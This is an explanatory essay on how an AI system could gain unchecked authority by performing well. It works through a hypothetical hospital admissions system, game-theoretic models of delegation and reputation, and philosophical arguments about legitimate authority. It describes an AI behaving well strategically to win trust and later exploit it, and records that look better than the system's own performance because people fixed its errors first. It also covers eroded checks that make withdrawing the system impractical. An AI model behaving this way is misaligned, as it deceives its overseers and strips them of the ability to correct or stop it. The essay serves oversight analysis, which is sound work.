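# How AI systems could gain unchecked authority by performing well

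## What the claim is and the terms it uses

One argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is that a system could gain unchecked authority by doing its work well. People come to trust an AI system that reliably helps them, so they give it more decisions to make and check those decisions less. If this goes on long enough, the argument goes, the system will hold authority that nobody can review, correct or take back, even though nobody planned this or used force.

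The claim is awkward for policy because it starts from AI systems performing well. People then lose the reason to keep watching that poor performance would give them, and those who relax their checks can point to real benefits.

### The chain, and a hospital

The claim is a chain of six steps. The AI performs well, people come to trust it, they delegate more to it, they check it less, they lose the skill and staff needed to check it, and withdrawal becomes so difficult that nobody attempts it.

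A hypothetical hospital's emergency department buys an AI system to advise on admissions. For each patient, the system recommends admission or discharge, and a doctor decides. During the first year, doctors write down their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and a committee of senior staff reviews the disagreements every month. The system is right more often than the doctors, and fewer patients come back within three days of going home.

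So the doctors begin to read the recommendation first, though no manager tells them to. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes this step in general terms, holding that a system that can only talk becomes an actor as fast as its user stops second-guessing it. A safety check at launch therefore measures something that later use will change.

In the second year management makes the recommendation the default. A doctor may still overrule it but must file a form explaining why. This makes overruling the system riskier for the doctor than agreeing with it, because if she overrules it and is wrong, the form has her name on it, whereas if she wrongly agrees, she has followed procedure. By the third year the system assigns beds directly at night, when few senior staff are working, and soon afterwards it does so day and night.

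The hospital now checks the system less. Doctors overrule it only a few times a week, so the committee finds little to discuss, starts meeting quarterly, and eventually reviews only complaints. This happens partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and partly because the hours staff spend confirming correct decisions look like waste in a budget. The hospital trusts the system because of its track record, the observed history of results from which people predict later conduct. But the useful part of that record was the comparison with doctors who judged independently, which nobody makes any more.

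The experienced bed managers retire and the hospital does not replace them. Junior doctors who trained alongside the system have never run admissions on a busy night. (How much real users of AI lose skill in this way is an empirical question.) In the sixth year, a nurse notices that the system quickly discharges old people who live alone, and that some of them do badly at home. The board would like to suspend the system during an investigation, but running admissions without it would take a dozen senior staff whom the hospital no longer employs. Waiting times would double, and some patients would die waiting. The board leaves the system on and asks the supplier to look into the problem.

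Each step was defensible when the hospital took it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could end or permanently disempower humanity, observes that the same can happen in institutions generally, where individually reasonable decisions can together weaken people's means of challenging decisions and revising objectives. It also points out that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the terms. Doctors don't recount blood cells by hand to check a hospital laboratory's analyser, for example, but the laboratory runs control samples through it and can buy another manufacturer's machine. Trust and delegation are therefore ordinary and mostly harmless, and the claim depends on the later steps, in which checking lapses and people can no longer reverse the delegation.

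Earlier versions of the argument cover those links only briefly. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, sets out one version as numbered premises (x-risk is short for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Its premises are that AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions, that people therefore allocate most decisions to them, that the systems can also manoeuvre their way into decisions nobody allocated, that humans lose control of the future, and that the future goes badly by human values. The page lists a key counterargument, that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far more capable than they are. This counterargument is strong against any argument that moves directly from superior ability to lost control. It is weaker against the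 hospital example, where superior ability did no damage until the hospital had given up its means of noticing mistakes and managing without the system.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) does describe the intermediate steps. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) Human deliberation comes to look slow and expensive, institutions delegate more, human capacity declines, people can no longer contest decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible. The paper presents each step as causing the next. Whether this happens in practice, and how often something interrupts the process, are empirical questions.

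### Terms

The hospital's board kept its formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, and can still switch the system off at any time. But it lost real authority, which is effective control over a decision, regardless of who holds the formal right. The hospital's rules and organisation chart record only formal authority, so someone reading them would find nothing wrong.

Oversight is the ability of others to see, question, correct and stop what a decision-maker does. These abilities can disappear at different times. The hospital could see every admission throughout because the system kept logs. But once the experienced staff left, it could no longer question those admissions or stop the system without hurting patients.

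Accountability is a duty to explain one's decisions to someone who can impose consequences. A doctor owes this duty to the body that licenses her, but the admissions system has no such duty, and its supplier's duties depend on the contract. Insulation is the protection of a decision-maker from outside scrutiny, instruction or removal. Legislators sometimes create it on purpose, for example by giving judges secure tenure. In the hospital, it arose unintentionally from staff shortages and the supplier's trade secrets.

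Authority is revocable when people can withdraw it in practice and would accept the consequences of doing so. It can stop being revocable without any change in the rules if people would no longer accept those consequences. Authority is unchecked when nobody except its holder can review, correct or withdraw it in practice.

"Benevolent performance" here means delivering real benefits to the people one serves, whether from good aims or from a wish to gain trust. A handover is a deliberate transfer of major decisions from people to AI systems. People disagree about whether a handover should ever happen. The hospital changed a default, then a night rota, then a committee's timetable, but it never made a handover.

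### Three cases that look alike

An AI system with good aims can still end up unchecked. Suppose the admissions system has the same goals as the hospital but has learned too little about old people who live alone. The harm is then unintended, and nobody is in a position to find the mistake. Some philosophers would see a wrong even if the system made no mistake. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines domination as illegitimate power over others and, following an argument from the philosopher Philip Pettit, allows that such power can exist without anyone exercising it. Power over others can also be legitimate, as in Bales's example of a basketball coach who directs the players' training with their consent and for their benefit. Unlike the players, who can leave the team, the patients in the hospital example have nowhere else to go.

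Strategic good behaviour, by contrast, means behaving well to gain trust or power that one will later use differently. AI Impacts quotes an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Many adults apply, and the child cannot tell from interviews, work trials and references which applicants have his interests at heart and which can merely appear reasonable while he is watching. The hospital has the same problem. An honest system and a strategic one would produce identical figures in the first year, because the strategic one benefits from admitting patients correctly until it has more to gain by doing something else. More good results of the same kind would not help the hospital tell the two systems apart.

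In the remaining case, the authority goes to the people in the company or government that controls the AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 specialists, quotes an expert who imagined people delegating more and more to tools owned by the top two AI companies, "increasing the de facto influence of the corporate owners". If the hospital's supplier can send out an update that changes how readily the system admits patients, the supplier has the real authority over admissions.

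These problems are easy to confuse because they look the same from inside the hospital, but they need different remedies. Research verifying an AI's aims would settle the worry that it is acting strategically. It would do little about an honest mistake that nobody can find, and nothing to stop a supplier from using a perfectly obedient system to serve its own interests.

### How this differs from a seizure of power

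Much writing on AI risk concerns takeover, which Bales defines as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. Bales distinguishes this from people using AI to seize power for themselves, and from AI making the world too complex for people to understand and shape. The victims of a seizure would resist it if they could. When AI systems gain authority by performing well, people hand it over lawfully and in small amounts, and are often better off for some time afterwards, so there is no obvious time to raise the alarm.

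The two paths can combine, since a strategic system might gain some authority by behaving well and then use it to take the rest. But they require different levels of AI capability. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI power, and considers the case for expecting such power speculative. To gain unchecked authority over one hospital's beds, a system would only need to be somewhat better than the staff at allocating them.

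*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how people could lose influence without a seizure of power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. People steer these systems openly through voting and consumer choice. They also steer them less visibly, and perhaps more powerfully, because the systems depend on human labour and thought. For example, a government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers cannot ignore them for long. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of steering weaken. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Problems also spread between systems, since a company can turn economic power into political influence and then use that influence to increase its profits. At the extreme, people can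 no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle to meet basic needs.

Their clearest historical support is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. That is evidence about a state's dependence on its citizens for money, but they have no comparable precedent for replacing human judgement. They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen these systems run without relying on people.

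Kulveit and colleagues come very close to the claim about good performance when they describe a state run largely by AI. Such a state might look "highly efficient and even benevolent", with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, while its citizens become less and less able to influence it. They add that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its instructions.

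"Gradual Disempowerment" attributes delegation to AI mainly to competition. Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose to firms that do not, so even a manager who distrusts AI has to delegate. The claim examined here adds a route that does not depend on competition. A public hospital with no competitor could pass through all six links because its staff trusted a system that had performed well. The claim also covers strategic good behaviour, which gradual disempowerment does not require. It is easier to test because it concerns one decision-maker at a time. A researcher can count how often doctors overrule the system, how many audits take place and how many staff could still do the job without it.

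This narrower focus limits the claim's scope. A hospital that cannot manage without its admissions system still answers to courts, regulators and a legislature. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic way of ever restoring it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests one way small losses might add up. People will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI acting alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work expresses values that people working without AI would not have expressed, important work moves away from human values even though a person is still involved in all of it.

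### A current result

There is already evidence for the first link, that AI performs well at consequential work. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study of medical diagnosis in *Science*, announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

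The test in *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, is more demanding than a written exam. The human or machine making the diagnosis receives a short summary that does not give the answer away, and must then ask questions, order tests and decide when to commit to a diagnosis. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case file and makes up a realistic result when the file lacks one. A second program grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale and counts a four or a five as correct.

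Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians on simulated cases, whereas a hospital would send many of the hardest cases to specialists. The study did not measure whether any patient got better. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) notes that none of the journal cases involves a patient who is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so they cannot show how often the system would find disease where there is none. This limit matters a great deal for a job like admissions, because an emergency department spends much of its time deciding who is well enough to go home. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date. Researchers from that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already reported that a different AI model outperformed doctors in a real-world setting, in a study covered by Michigan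 Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

Even if the hospital trial succeeds, it will show only that the system performs well. We can't determine from any accuracy score how much doctors would then defer to the system, or whether hospitals would keep paying people to check it.

### Why the comparisons are with bankers, doctors and officials

No AI system has yet held major public authority for decades, so people look to human cases for evidence on the later links. Central banks are a natural choice because legislatures gave unelected specialists control over interest rates, largely expecting low inflation, and inflation figures are public. Doctors hold authority over patients who mostly cannot judge their treatment, and the profession has long had a large say in who may practise. Some appointed officials delivered results for so long that the politicians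 who appointed them found it hard to remove them. In each case outsiders depended on expertise they did not share, and enough time has passed to see what happened to the checks on that authority.

Such a history can prove that a step in the process is possible. If an official's good results led his superiors to stop checking him, then that step has happened at least once among people, and the details may show what would have prevented it. A safeguard that kept a successful central bank accountable is likewise worth trying elsewhere.

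Historical cases can't show how often good performance leads to unchecked authority. Biographers write about the officials who became untouchable and seldom about the many capable ones who kept their superiors informed and retired on schedule, so a collection of famous cases will make this outcome look more likely than it is. History also can't settle whether the same mechanism applies to machines, which differ from officials in ways that could make it either weaker or stronger. A hospital can rerun last year's patients through its admissions system overnight to look for errors, which no legislature can do with a central banker. But central bankers leave office and their successors see things differently, whereas a supplier can install the same system in every hospital in a country, with the same blind spot about old people who live alone.

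## Formal models of trust, checking and delegation

Economists and game theorists have modelled parts of the process by which good performance could lead to unchecked authority, mostly with companies, spies and advisers in mind. A model can establish that, under given assumptions, a sensible overseer would check less as an agent improves, but only data can show how much less real overseers check. How far these results apply to an AI system depends on which of the assumptions hold for it.

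### Why a sensible overseer checks less

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models an overseer who has the formal right to choose a project and an agent who looks for projects and proposes one. Some projects would do serious harm, so neither would choose one at random. The overseer can also investigate the projects herself, but this takes effort. If she learns how they would turn out, she picks her own favourite. If she learns nothing, she approves the agent's proposal, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. The agent then has real authority over the decision, although the overseer could overrule him.

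Let e be the chance that the agent has an informed proposal, and E the chance that the overseer's own investigation succeeds, which measures how much she checks. Let α measure how far their aims match: when the agent's favourite project goes ahead, she gets on average a fraction α of what her own favourite would have given her. A simple version sets the value of her favourite project at 1 and the cost of checking at E²/2, so that each extra bit of checking costs more than the last. Her expected payoff is

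E + (1 − E)αe − E²/2.

The first term covers cases where she finds out for herself, and the second covers cases where she relies on the agent. At the margin, more checking raises her payoff by 1 − αe, because it replaces a payoff of αe with a payoff of 1, and the added effort lowers it by E. She therefore stops at E = 1 − αe. The agent in effect makes the decision whenever he has a proposal and she has learned nothing, which is a share (1 − E)e of cases. With α at 0.9, the results are as follows.

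| Chance of an informed proposal (e) | Checking (E) | Share of decisions the agent makes | Overseer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

As the agent improves, the overseer cuts her checking by almost three quarters, and the agent's share of the decisions rises from less than a quarter to about four fifths. She has no automation bias, and she is better off at every step. Training staff to resist automation bias would not stop the decline in checking, because checking has become a poor use of her time.

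Aghion and Tirole show that an overseer is also more likely to approve without much investigation when a decision is urgent, and that she checks each agent less when she has many of them. They see an advantage in this, because agents in their model work harder when they expect to get their way. That advantage probably doesn't apply to the hospital's admissions system, since its skill comes from training and won't improve because doctors overrule it less. The model's account of the overseer applies more easily, since it requires only that checking takes effort.

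The result also depends on when she checks. The formula E = 1 − αe applies when she investigates at the same time as the agent, like the doctors who wrote down their own judgement before seeing the recommendation. If she waits for a proposal before deciding whether to investigate, she already knows that the agent has one, so she checks at E = 1 − α, which is 0.1 here, however often the agent has something to propose. Better performance then doesn't reduce her checking of each proposal, which is low from the start. When e is 0.5, reading the proposal first cuts her checking from 0.55 to 0.1, a slightly larger fall than the one in the table. A hospital that wants its doctors to keep checking should therefore care a great deal about whether they see the recommendation before or after making their own judgement.

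Aghion and Tirole also consider authority that the overseer can take back. The agent goes ahead without approval, and the overseer reviews the project afterwards. She loses an amount c if she stops it, so she steps in only when she would gain more than c by doing so. They compare this to impeaching a president or replacing managers through a takeover. In the hospital, c rose every time an experienced bed manager retired. Once c exceeds anything the overseer could gain by stepping in, she never does, even though she keeps the right to. This condition defines precisely when authority stops being revocable. But Aghion and Tirole treat c as fixed, so their model does not show that delegation itself raises it.

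### When she is wrong about the agent's aims

In the simplest case, α is the chance that the overseer and the agent prefer the same project, and the agent's favourite is worth nothing to her when they differ. Suppose e is 0.95 and α is 0.5, but she believes α is 0.9. She sets her level of checking at 0.145 when it should be 0.525. She expects a worthless project chosen by the agent to go ahead in 8% of decisions, but this happens in 41%. Her payoff is 0.54 instead of the 0.87 she expected, and checking at 0.525 would have given her 0.61.

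The loss from checking too little is half the square of her error about α, times e². The same misjudgement of an agent's aims therefore produces a loss of 0.02 when e is 0.5 and 0.07 when e is 0.95. The loss is over three times as large with the better agent because she leaves more to him.

These figures assume that a bad proposal is worthless but not harmful. Aghion and Tirole keep α above zero, so approving a proposal blindly is always better than doing nothing. If α were −1, the agent's favourite project would do as much harm as the overseer's own favourite would do good. An overseer who still believed α was 0.9 would then lose 0.68 on average, and would have done better to reject every proposal unread.

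Yet a mistake this large should not last. Over 1,000 decisions, an overseer who checks at 0.145 will investigate about 138 cases in which the agent also has a proposal. She expects to disagree with the agent in about 14 of them but will disagree in about 69. A few dozen checks would make her suspicious. So even a low level of checking gives good protection against an agent whose aims are merely different, if her checks find the truth and the agent behaves the same way throughout.

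The agent can often make it easier for the principal to investigate, for instance by telling her which projects are worth a look, and Aghion and Tirole work out when he would want to. If she learns the facts, he gets a fraction β of the benefit he would have had from his own favourite project. If she doesn't, he gets his own way with probability e. So he helps her only when β is greater than e. An agent with a β of 0.9 would help her to check him when e is 0.5 but would keep quiet when e is 0.95, because he is then good enough at the job to do better if she stays uninformed.

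Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, finds this kind of power in Chinese history. After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders to regional commanders because the civil service was too slow. Over time, the eunuchs came to decide which reports reached the emperor first and which could wait, though he still had the final say on everything he saw. Niu argues that AI systems which retrieve documents, rank them and draft recommendations occupy the same position, since approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the evidence behind it. The history only illustrates a mechanism, but it points to a weakness in Aghion and Tirole's model, which assumes that a successful investigation always reveals the truth. An overseer who investigates using files that the agent selected may learn little, even from frequent checks.

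### An enemy who behaves like a friend

An agent can also change his behaviour over time. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust another person and can judge that person's motives only by their actions. People become credible by repeatedly providing accurate information or useful services. This can support long partnerships without a binding contract, but it also gives an enemy a reason to be helpful while the stakes are low and exploit the resulting trust when they are high. Partnerships last "until someone cashes in", as Salonen and Wiberg (1987) summarise it in *Reputation Pays*.

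How much an overseer learns from good behaviour depends on how often an enemy would have behaved badly by then. Say she starts with a 10% estimate that the agent is an enemy. A friend always behaves well, and an enemy behaves well in each round with probability q. After n good rounds, her estimate should be

0.1qⁿ / (0.1qⁿ + 0.9).

If a friendly agent always performs well and an enemy does so in each round with probability q, good results lower the estimated chance that the agent is an enemy. Starting from 10%, the estimate falls to about 1.3% after 20 good rounds if q is 0.9, but only to 8.3% if q is 0.99. If the enemy imitates a friend perfectly, the estimate stays at 10% however many rounds there are. Good results are therefore evidence of good aims only if an agent with bad aims would sometimes have performed badly.

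A careful overseer would know this and would not be too reassured by a perfect record. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested whether people are that careful with a game like Sobel's. In each of 20 rounds, a sender saw whether the right answer was 0 or 1 and sent a message about it. A receiver then picked a number between 0 and 1, earned more the closer it was to the answer, and found out whether the message had been true. The fifth round counted five times as much as the others. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth, and the rest were people who gained when the receiver was wrong. Receivers knew that the human senders lied about half the time overall.

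Roughly 27% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. Receivers trusted them too much, and these senders earned more than the others. Ettinger and Jehiel think that most players reasoned crudely, as if human senders lied at random in every round. Someone who lies at random has a one in sixteen chance of telling the truth four times in a row, so a receiver who reasons this way would raise her estimate that she is dealing with a machine from 20% to 80% by the fifth round, when the lie comes. Telling receivers what human senders wanted made little difference the first two times they played, though the receivers learned something after that.

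When the game ended straight after the important round, only 5% of senders used the trick, although in theory the ending should have made no difference. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that people are less inclined to count on their opponent being naive when the important round is plainly the last. If so, the trick is more tempting when an important decision looks like one more in a long series, as most decisions in a hospital or a ministry do.

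Starting an agent on small decisions is an obvious precaution, meant to expose a bad one while little is at stake. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows that this can make sense even when it exposes no one. In the model, a person with useful information passes it to a decision-maker who may secretly be biased, and chooses how much is at stake in each round. If the possible conflict between them is large, the best plan is to begin with very small stakes and raise them quickly later. A biased decision-maker then acts impartially just often enough to stay credible. The person with the information prefers this to exposing him at once, because it brings impartial decisions in the meantime. But the stakes are highest in the last round, when a biased decision-maker has no reputation left to protect. Gradual promotion can therefore secure good service for a while,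 but an agent who completes it may still have bad aims.

In all of these games, the victim has some protection that an unchecked AI system would remove. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in such models, exploitation typically destroys later trust. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, a sensible receiver who catches one lie ignores the sender from then on, so a betrayal does only one round of damage. The hospital's board could not have done this, because by the sixth year it had no other way to run admissions.

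### How much a clean record rules out

Even without strategic behaviour, a good record supports less confidence in a system than people tend to think. If a system's true failure rate were 0.1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of making 3,000 decisions without a failure. A clean record of that length therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of decisions. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 at the same confidence would require 300,000 decisions without a failure.

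This calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If reviewers catch only one failure in ten, the same clean record supports an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. When the hospital discharged an old person who lived alone, it never counted this as a failure, so those cases made the record look better. The same doubt applies to whole countries. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Those countries may have had fewer failures or dealt with them quietly.

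The calculation also assumes that future decisions resemble past ones. If one decision in a thousand is a crisis, a record of 3,000 decisions will contain about three crises, and three successes rule out only a crisis failure rate above 63%. A system that fails in half of all crises would still have a one-in-eight chance of handling all three successfully.

Finance offers a real example. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, a talk to a conference on banking supervision, put the frequency of financial crises at one year in 43. A system that makes one decision each working day takes about twelve years to make 3,000. If crises arrive at random at that rate, there is about a 75% chance that none occurs in those twelve years, and the record would then give almost no evidence of how the system would handle one.

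### Promotion to harder work

Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that institutions will give AI the harder work anyway. He argues that AI wins people's trust by doing easy jobs well, and "we may end up with the AI version of the Peter principle", the half-joking rule that organisations promote people for doing well in their current job until they reach a job they can't do. In a fuller wording, in Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025), AI "gets promoted to increasingly sophisticated tasks". Danielsson adds that AI will become essential whatever senior managers want. He thinks that as long as AI saves enough money, promises to always keep a human in the loop are usually not credible.

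Danielsson, in *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, ranks a central bank's work by how well it suits AI. Enforcing detailed rules on banks and running payment systems suit it best, because the rules are clear and the same events recur. Economic analysis and forecasting come next. Managing crises suits it least, because each crisis is nearly unique and the authorities may have to set their goals while it happens. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect AI to take on the less suitable work "by stealth", even where the authorities would prefer caution, because it is cheaper and does better on specific tasks.

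Danielsson's claim that a record in routine work is poor evidence about crises follows from the statistics above. His claim that AI will do badly in a crisis is weaker. He relies on the shortage of crisis data and says that AI lacks the intuition to borrow solutions from unrelated fields. But his own slides mention a Google system that spent two days on a problem about drug-resistant bacteria that a team at Imperial College London had worked on for years, and produced five valid hypotheses, one of them new. Human central bankers also face most crises for the first time. An AI system might handle the next one better than they would, though the institution would still have promoted it without knowing this in advance.

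Human correction can make the evidence worse. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, uses the word "masking" for what happens when people judge an AI system by its results after someone has fixed its mistakes. In his worked example, the system's own record shows it getting 66.7% of tasks right, and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. The finished work is then about 90% right, which makes the system look 35% more competent than its own record. (The exact figure depends on how one scores old evidence. With a more neutral starting assumption, which Azevedo also gives, the gap would be 23%.)

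Masking also hides decline. If the system's own success rate fell from 66.7% to 50%, the success rate of the finished work would fall only from 90% to 85%. An overseer who used the 90% figure to decide how much to check would check too little, because that figure already includes the corrections made in review. In the simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model, with the success rate used as e and α set to 0.9, she would set her checking at 0.19, when the system's own rate of 66.7% calls for 0.40.

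Azevedo derived this from equations and simulations, assuming that the reviewer's catch rate stays constant. Experiments are needed to measure how well people catch an AI system's errors. He proposes a simple remedy, which is to record what the system produced before anyone corrected it and base the system's authority on that record.

### Why reputation can keep an agent honest

Concern for reputation can also work in the overseer's favour. The economist Bengt Holmström showed how with the career-concerns model in *Managerial Incentive Problems: A Dynamic Perspective* (1999). A manager's results each year are the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the results, and neither they nor the manager know the manager's ability for certain. Next year's pay depends on what employers then believe about that ability, so the manager works hard now to look able later. Employers expect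 this effort and allow for it when judging the results, but the manager still can't slack off, because they would take the poor results as a sign of low ability. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in the model and found that its conclusions remain qualitatively the same.

In a simplified version, the manager looks only one year ahead and effort a has a disutility of a²/2. The manager's effort then equals the weight k that employers give to the latest year's results. If ability and luck vary equally, k is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second and 1/21 in the twentieth. By then, one more year hardly changes employers' view of the manager. A long record therefore weakens the incentive that helped to produce it. The incentive lasts longer if ability keeps changing, because old results go out of date. The same applies to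 an AI system that its supplier often updates, so its users should give its latest results more weight than its older ones.

Managers lose the career incentive to work hard if nothing they do can ever affect their position. Let s be the chance that employers can still act on what they believe, by changing the manager's pay or ending the job. Effort is then s times k. In the first year k is 0.5, so the manager's effort is 0.5 if s is 1, 0.05 if s is 0.1, and zero if s is zero. Real people also work hard from pride or habit, which the model leaves out, so they would lose only the part of their effort that comes from concern about their careers.

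Holmström and Sobel reach different conclusions because their assumptions differ. In Holmström's model, people are unsure of the manager's ability, and he has no large gain to make by betraying them. In Sobel's, they are unsure of the agent's aims, and the agent may get a chance at such a gain. To find how large that gain must be, suppose that each round of trusted work is worth 1 to an agent, who values each later round at 95% of the one before it. Remaining trusted forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), which is 20. If betrayal ends the relationship, the agent benefits from it only when it brings in more than 20 at once. An overseer who can dismiss the agent, and who never puts more than 20 at stake in a single decision, will therefore get good service even if the agent's aims are hostile.

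If the overseer can no longer dismiss the agent, he can betray her and keep his position, so he benefits from betrayal whenever it brings him more than 1. His aims and abilities haven't changed, but he now has reason to betray her for far smaller gains. The calculation assumes that the agent values his future position. It is doubtful that an AI system does, and Danielsson thinks the usual rewards and punishments don't work on AI, though the company that supplies it could still lose customers.

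## Does good performance justify authority?

An overseer may have good reason to check a capable agent less, but that does not give the agent a right to decide for her, let alone for other people. Suppose the hospital's admissions system had good aims, an honest record and no blind spot about old people who live alone. Whether it should then have authority over admissions is a moral question that better data on its accuracy would not settle. Philosophers worked on this question, mostly about governments and human experts, long before anyone could build such a system.

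### The case for yes

The strongest argument that good performance justifies authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate when the people under it would better do what they already have reason to do by following its instructions than by deciding for themselves.

Raz models authority on arbitration. Suppose two business partners can't agree how to divide their profits and ask an arbitrator to decide. She should base her decision on the reasons that already apply to their dispute, such as who did the work. Her decision then replaces those reasons, and the partners should stop weighing them. Arbitration would be pointless if each partner still did whatever he thought fair.

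Some arithmetic supports the claim that people should stop weighing the reasons themselves. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, the admissions system decides 93 correctly and a doctor working alone decides 85 correctly, and that they disagree about 14. Because the only choices are to admit or discharge, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, the system in 11 cases and the doctor in 3. If the doctor overrules the system in half of these disagreements, picked at random, on average she corrects 1.5 mistakes and introduces 5.5, which lowers the number of correct decisions from 93 to 89. She improves on the system only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the same point about chess in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*: a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would make Carlsen play worse.

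People already have reason to want certain things, such as to avoid disease and war. By Raz's argument, if an AI system were better than they are at working out how to achieve these goals, they would serve their own ends by obeying it. Raz's test doesn't require that an authority be human or elected, or that anyone has agreed to it. The argument is hard to dismiss because it relies only on people's own reasons, so someone who refuses to follow a better judge does worse by her own standards.

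### Raz's own limits

Raz's account gives an AI only limited authority, because his test applies to one person and one subject at a time. He wrote that a government may have authority over most people about drug safety, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than it does. Similarly, an AI's good record in hospital admissions supports its authority over admissions, but not over the hospital's budget.

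In a later essay, *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz added that authority extends only to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. A patient choosing between another round of chemotherapy and a few months at home may want advice, but it matters that she makes the choice, even if a machine could predict more accurately which option she would regret. It is less clear how far this exception applies to decisions a whole country makes together. The more a nation's choice of its own future resembles a patient's choice of treatment, rather than the choice of a safe dose, the less room Raz's theory leaves for AI government.

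According to the same essay, an authority is legitimate only if people can know that it is, because an authority is useful only to people who can reliably tell that they should follow it. By the sixth year, nobody was comparing the hospital admissions system's decisions with independent judgements. Even if the system was still the best judge available, the staff had no good grounds for believing so. On Raz's account, then, oversight is part of what makes authority legitimate, and an AI that performed so well that people stopped checking it altogether would lose its justification for having authority.

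Raz also does not ask people to follow an authority no matter what mistakes it makes. He distinguishes large mistakes from clear ones, using the example of a long sum. If exactly one of the numbers includes a fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum, even if the error is tiny, whereas a total that is off by thousands may look normal. Doctors could therefore accept the system's judgement on close calls and still stop it from discharging an unconscious patient. This would not have protected the old people who lived alone, because each discharge looked reasonable.

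A system's record may also leave out what matters to the people under its authority. The hospital counted how many patients came back within three days. An old man may care more about dying in his own bed, so a system that did well by the hospital's measure could serve him badly. In Raz's terms, good results justify authority over him only if he has reason to care about them.

### Knowing best and being in charge

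David Estlund, a political philosopher, accepts that some people know better than others what a society should do. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he denies that this puts them in charge, and calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy". His argument can be put like this:

1. Nobody has a right to rule others except on grounds that all reasonable people among them could accept.
2. Whoever the proposed expert is, some reasonable people could doubt that the expert's judgement should prevail.
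3. So knowing best does not by itself give anyone a right to rule.

Estlund supports the second premise by pointing out that a group that is better educated than everyone else may also share a bias that nobody has yet identified. An AI system that one company trained could have such a bias too.

The best reply comes from elsewhere in Estlund's book. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured. He never agreed to obey her, but refusing would be wrong, and Estlund concludes that his refusal does not free him from her authority. A defender of AI rule could argue that if an AI could prevent a great many deaths, refusing to let it take charge would also be wrong, and so would not free people from its authority. This argument works fairly well for emergencies, but the flight attendant's authority covers only the rescue and ends when the ambulances arrive.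 To justify lasting and general authority this way, the defender would have to show that refusing it was wrong at every moment and on every subject, including subjects on which reasonable people disagree about what a good result would be.

Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than a coin toss would, and because people can accept this without agreeing on who the experts are.

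### The kindly master

Philip Pettit's objection would apply even if everybody agreed that the AI knew best. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that freedom means not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power, and that a slave with a kind master therefore isn't free. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave lives as he likes only because the master allows it. For AI, the argument runs:

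1. People are unfree to the extent that someone else could interfere in their choices at will, even if it never happens.
2. An AI system with unchecked authority could interfere in people's choices at will.
3. So people under such a system are unfree, however well it treats them.

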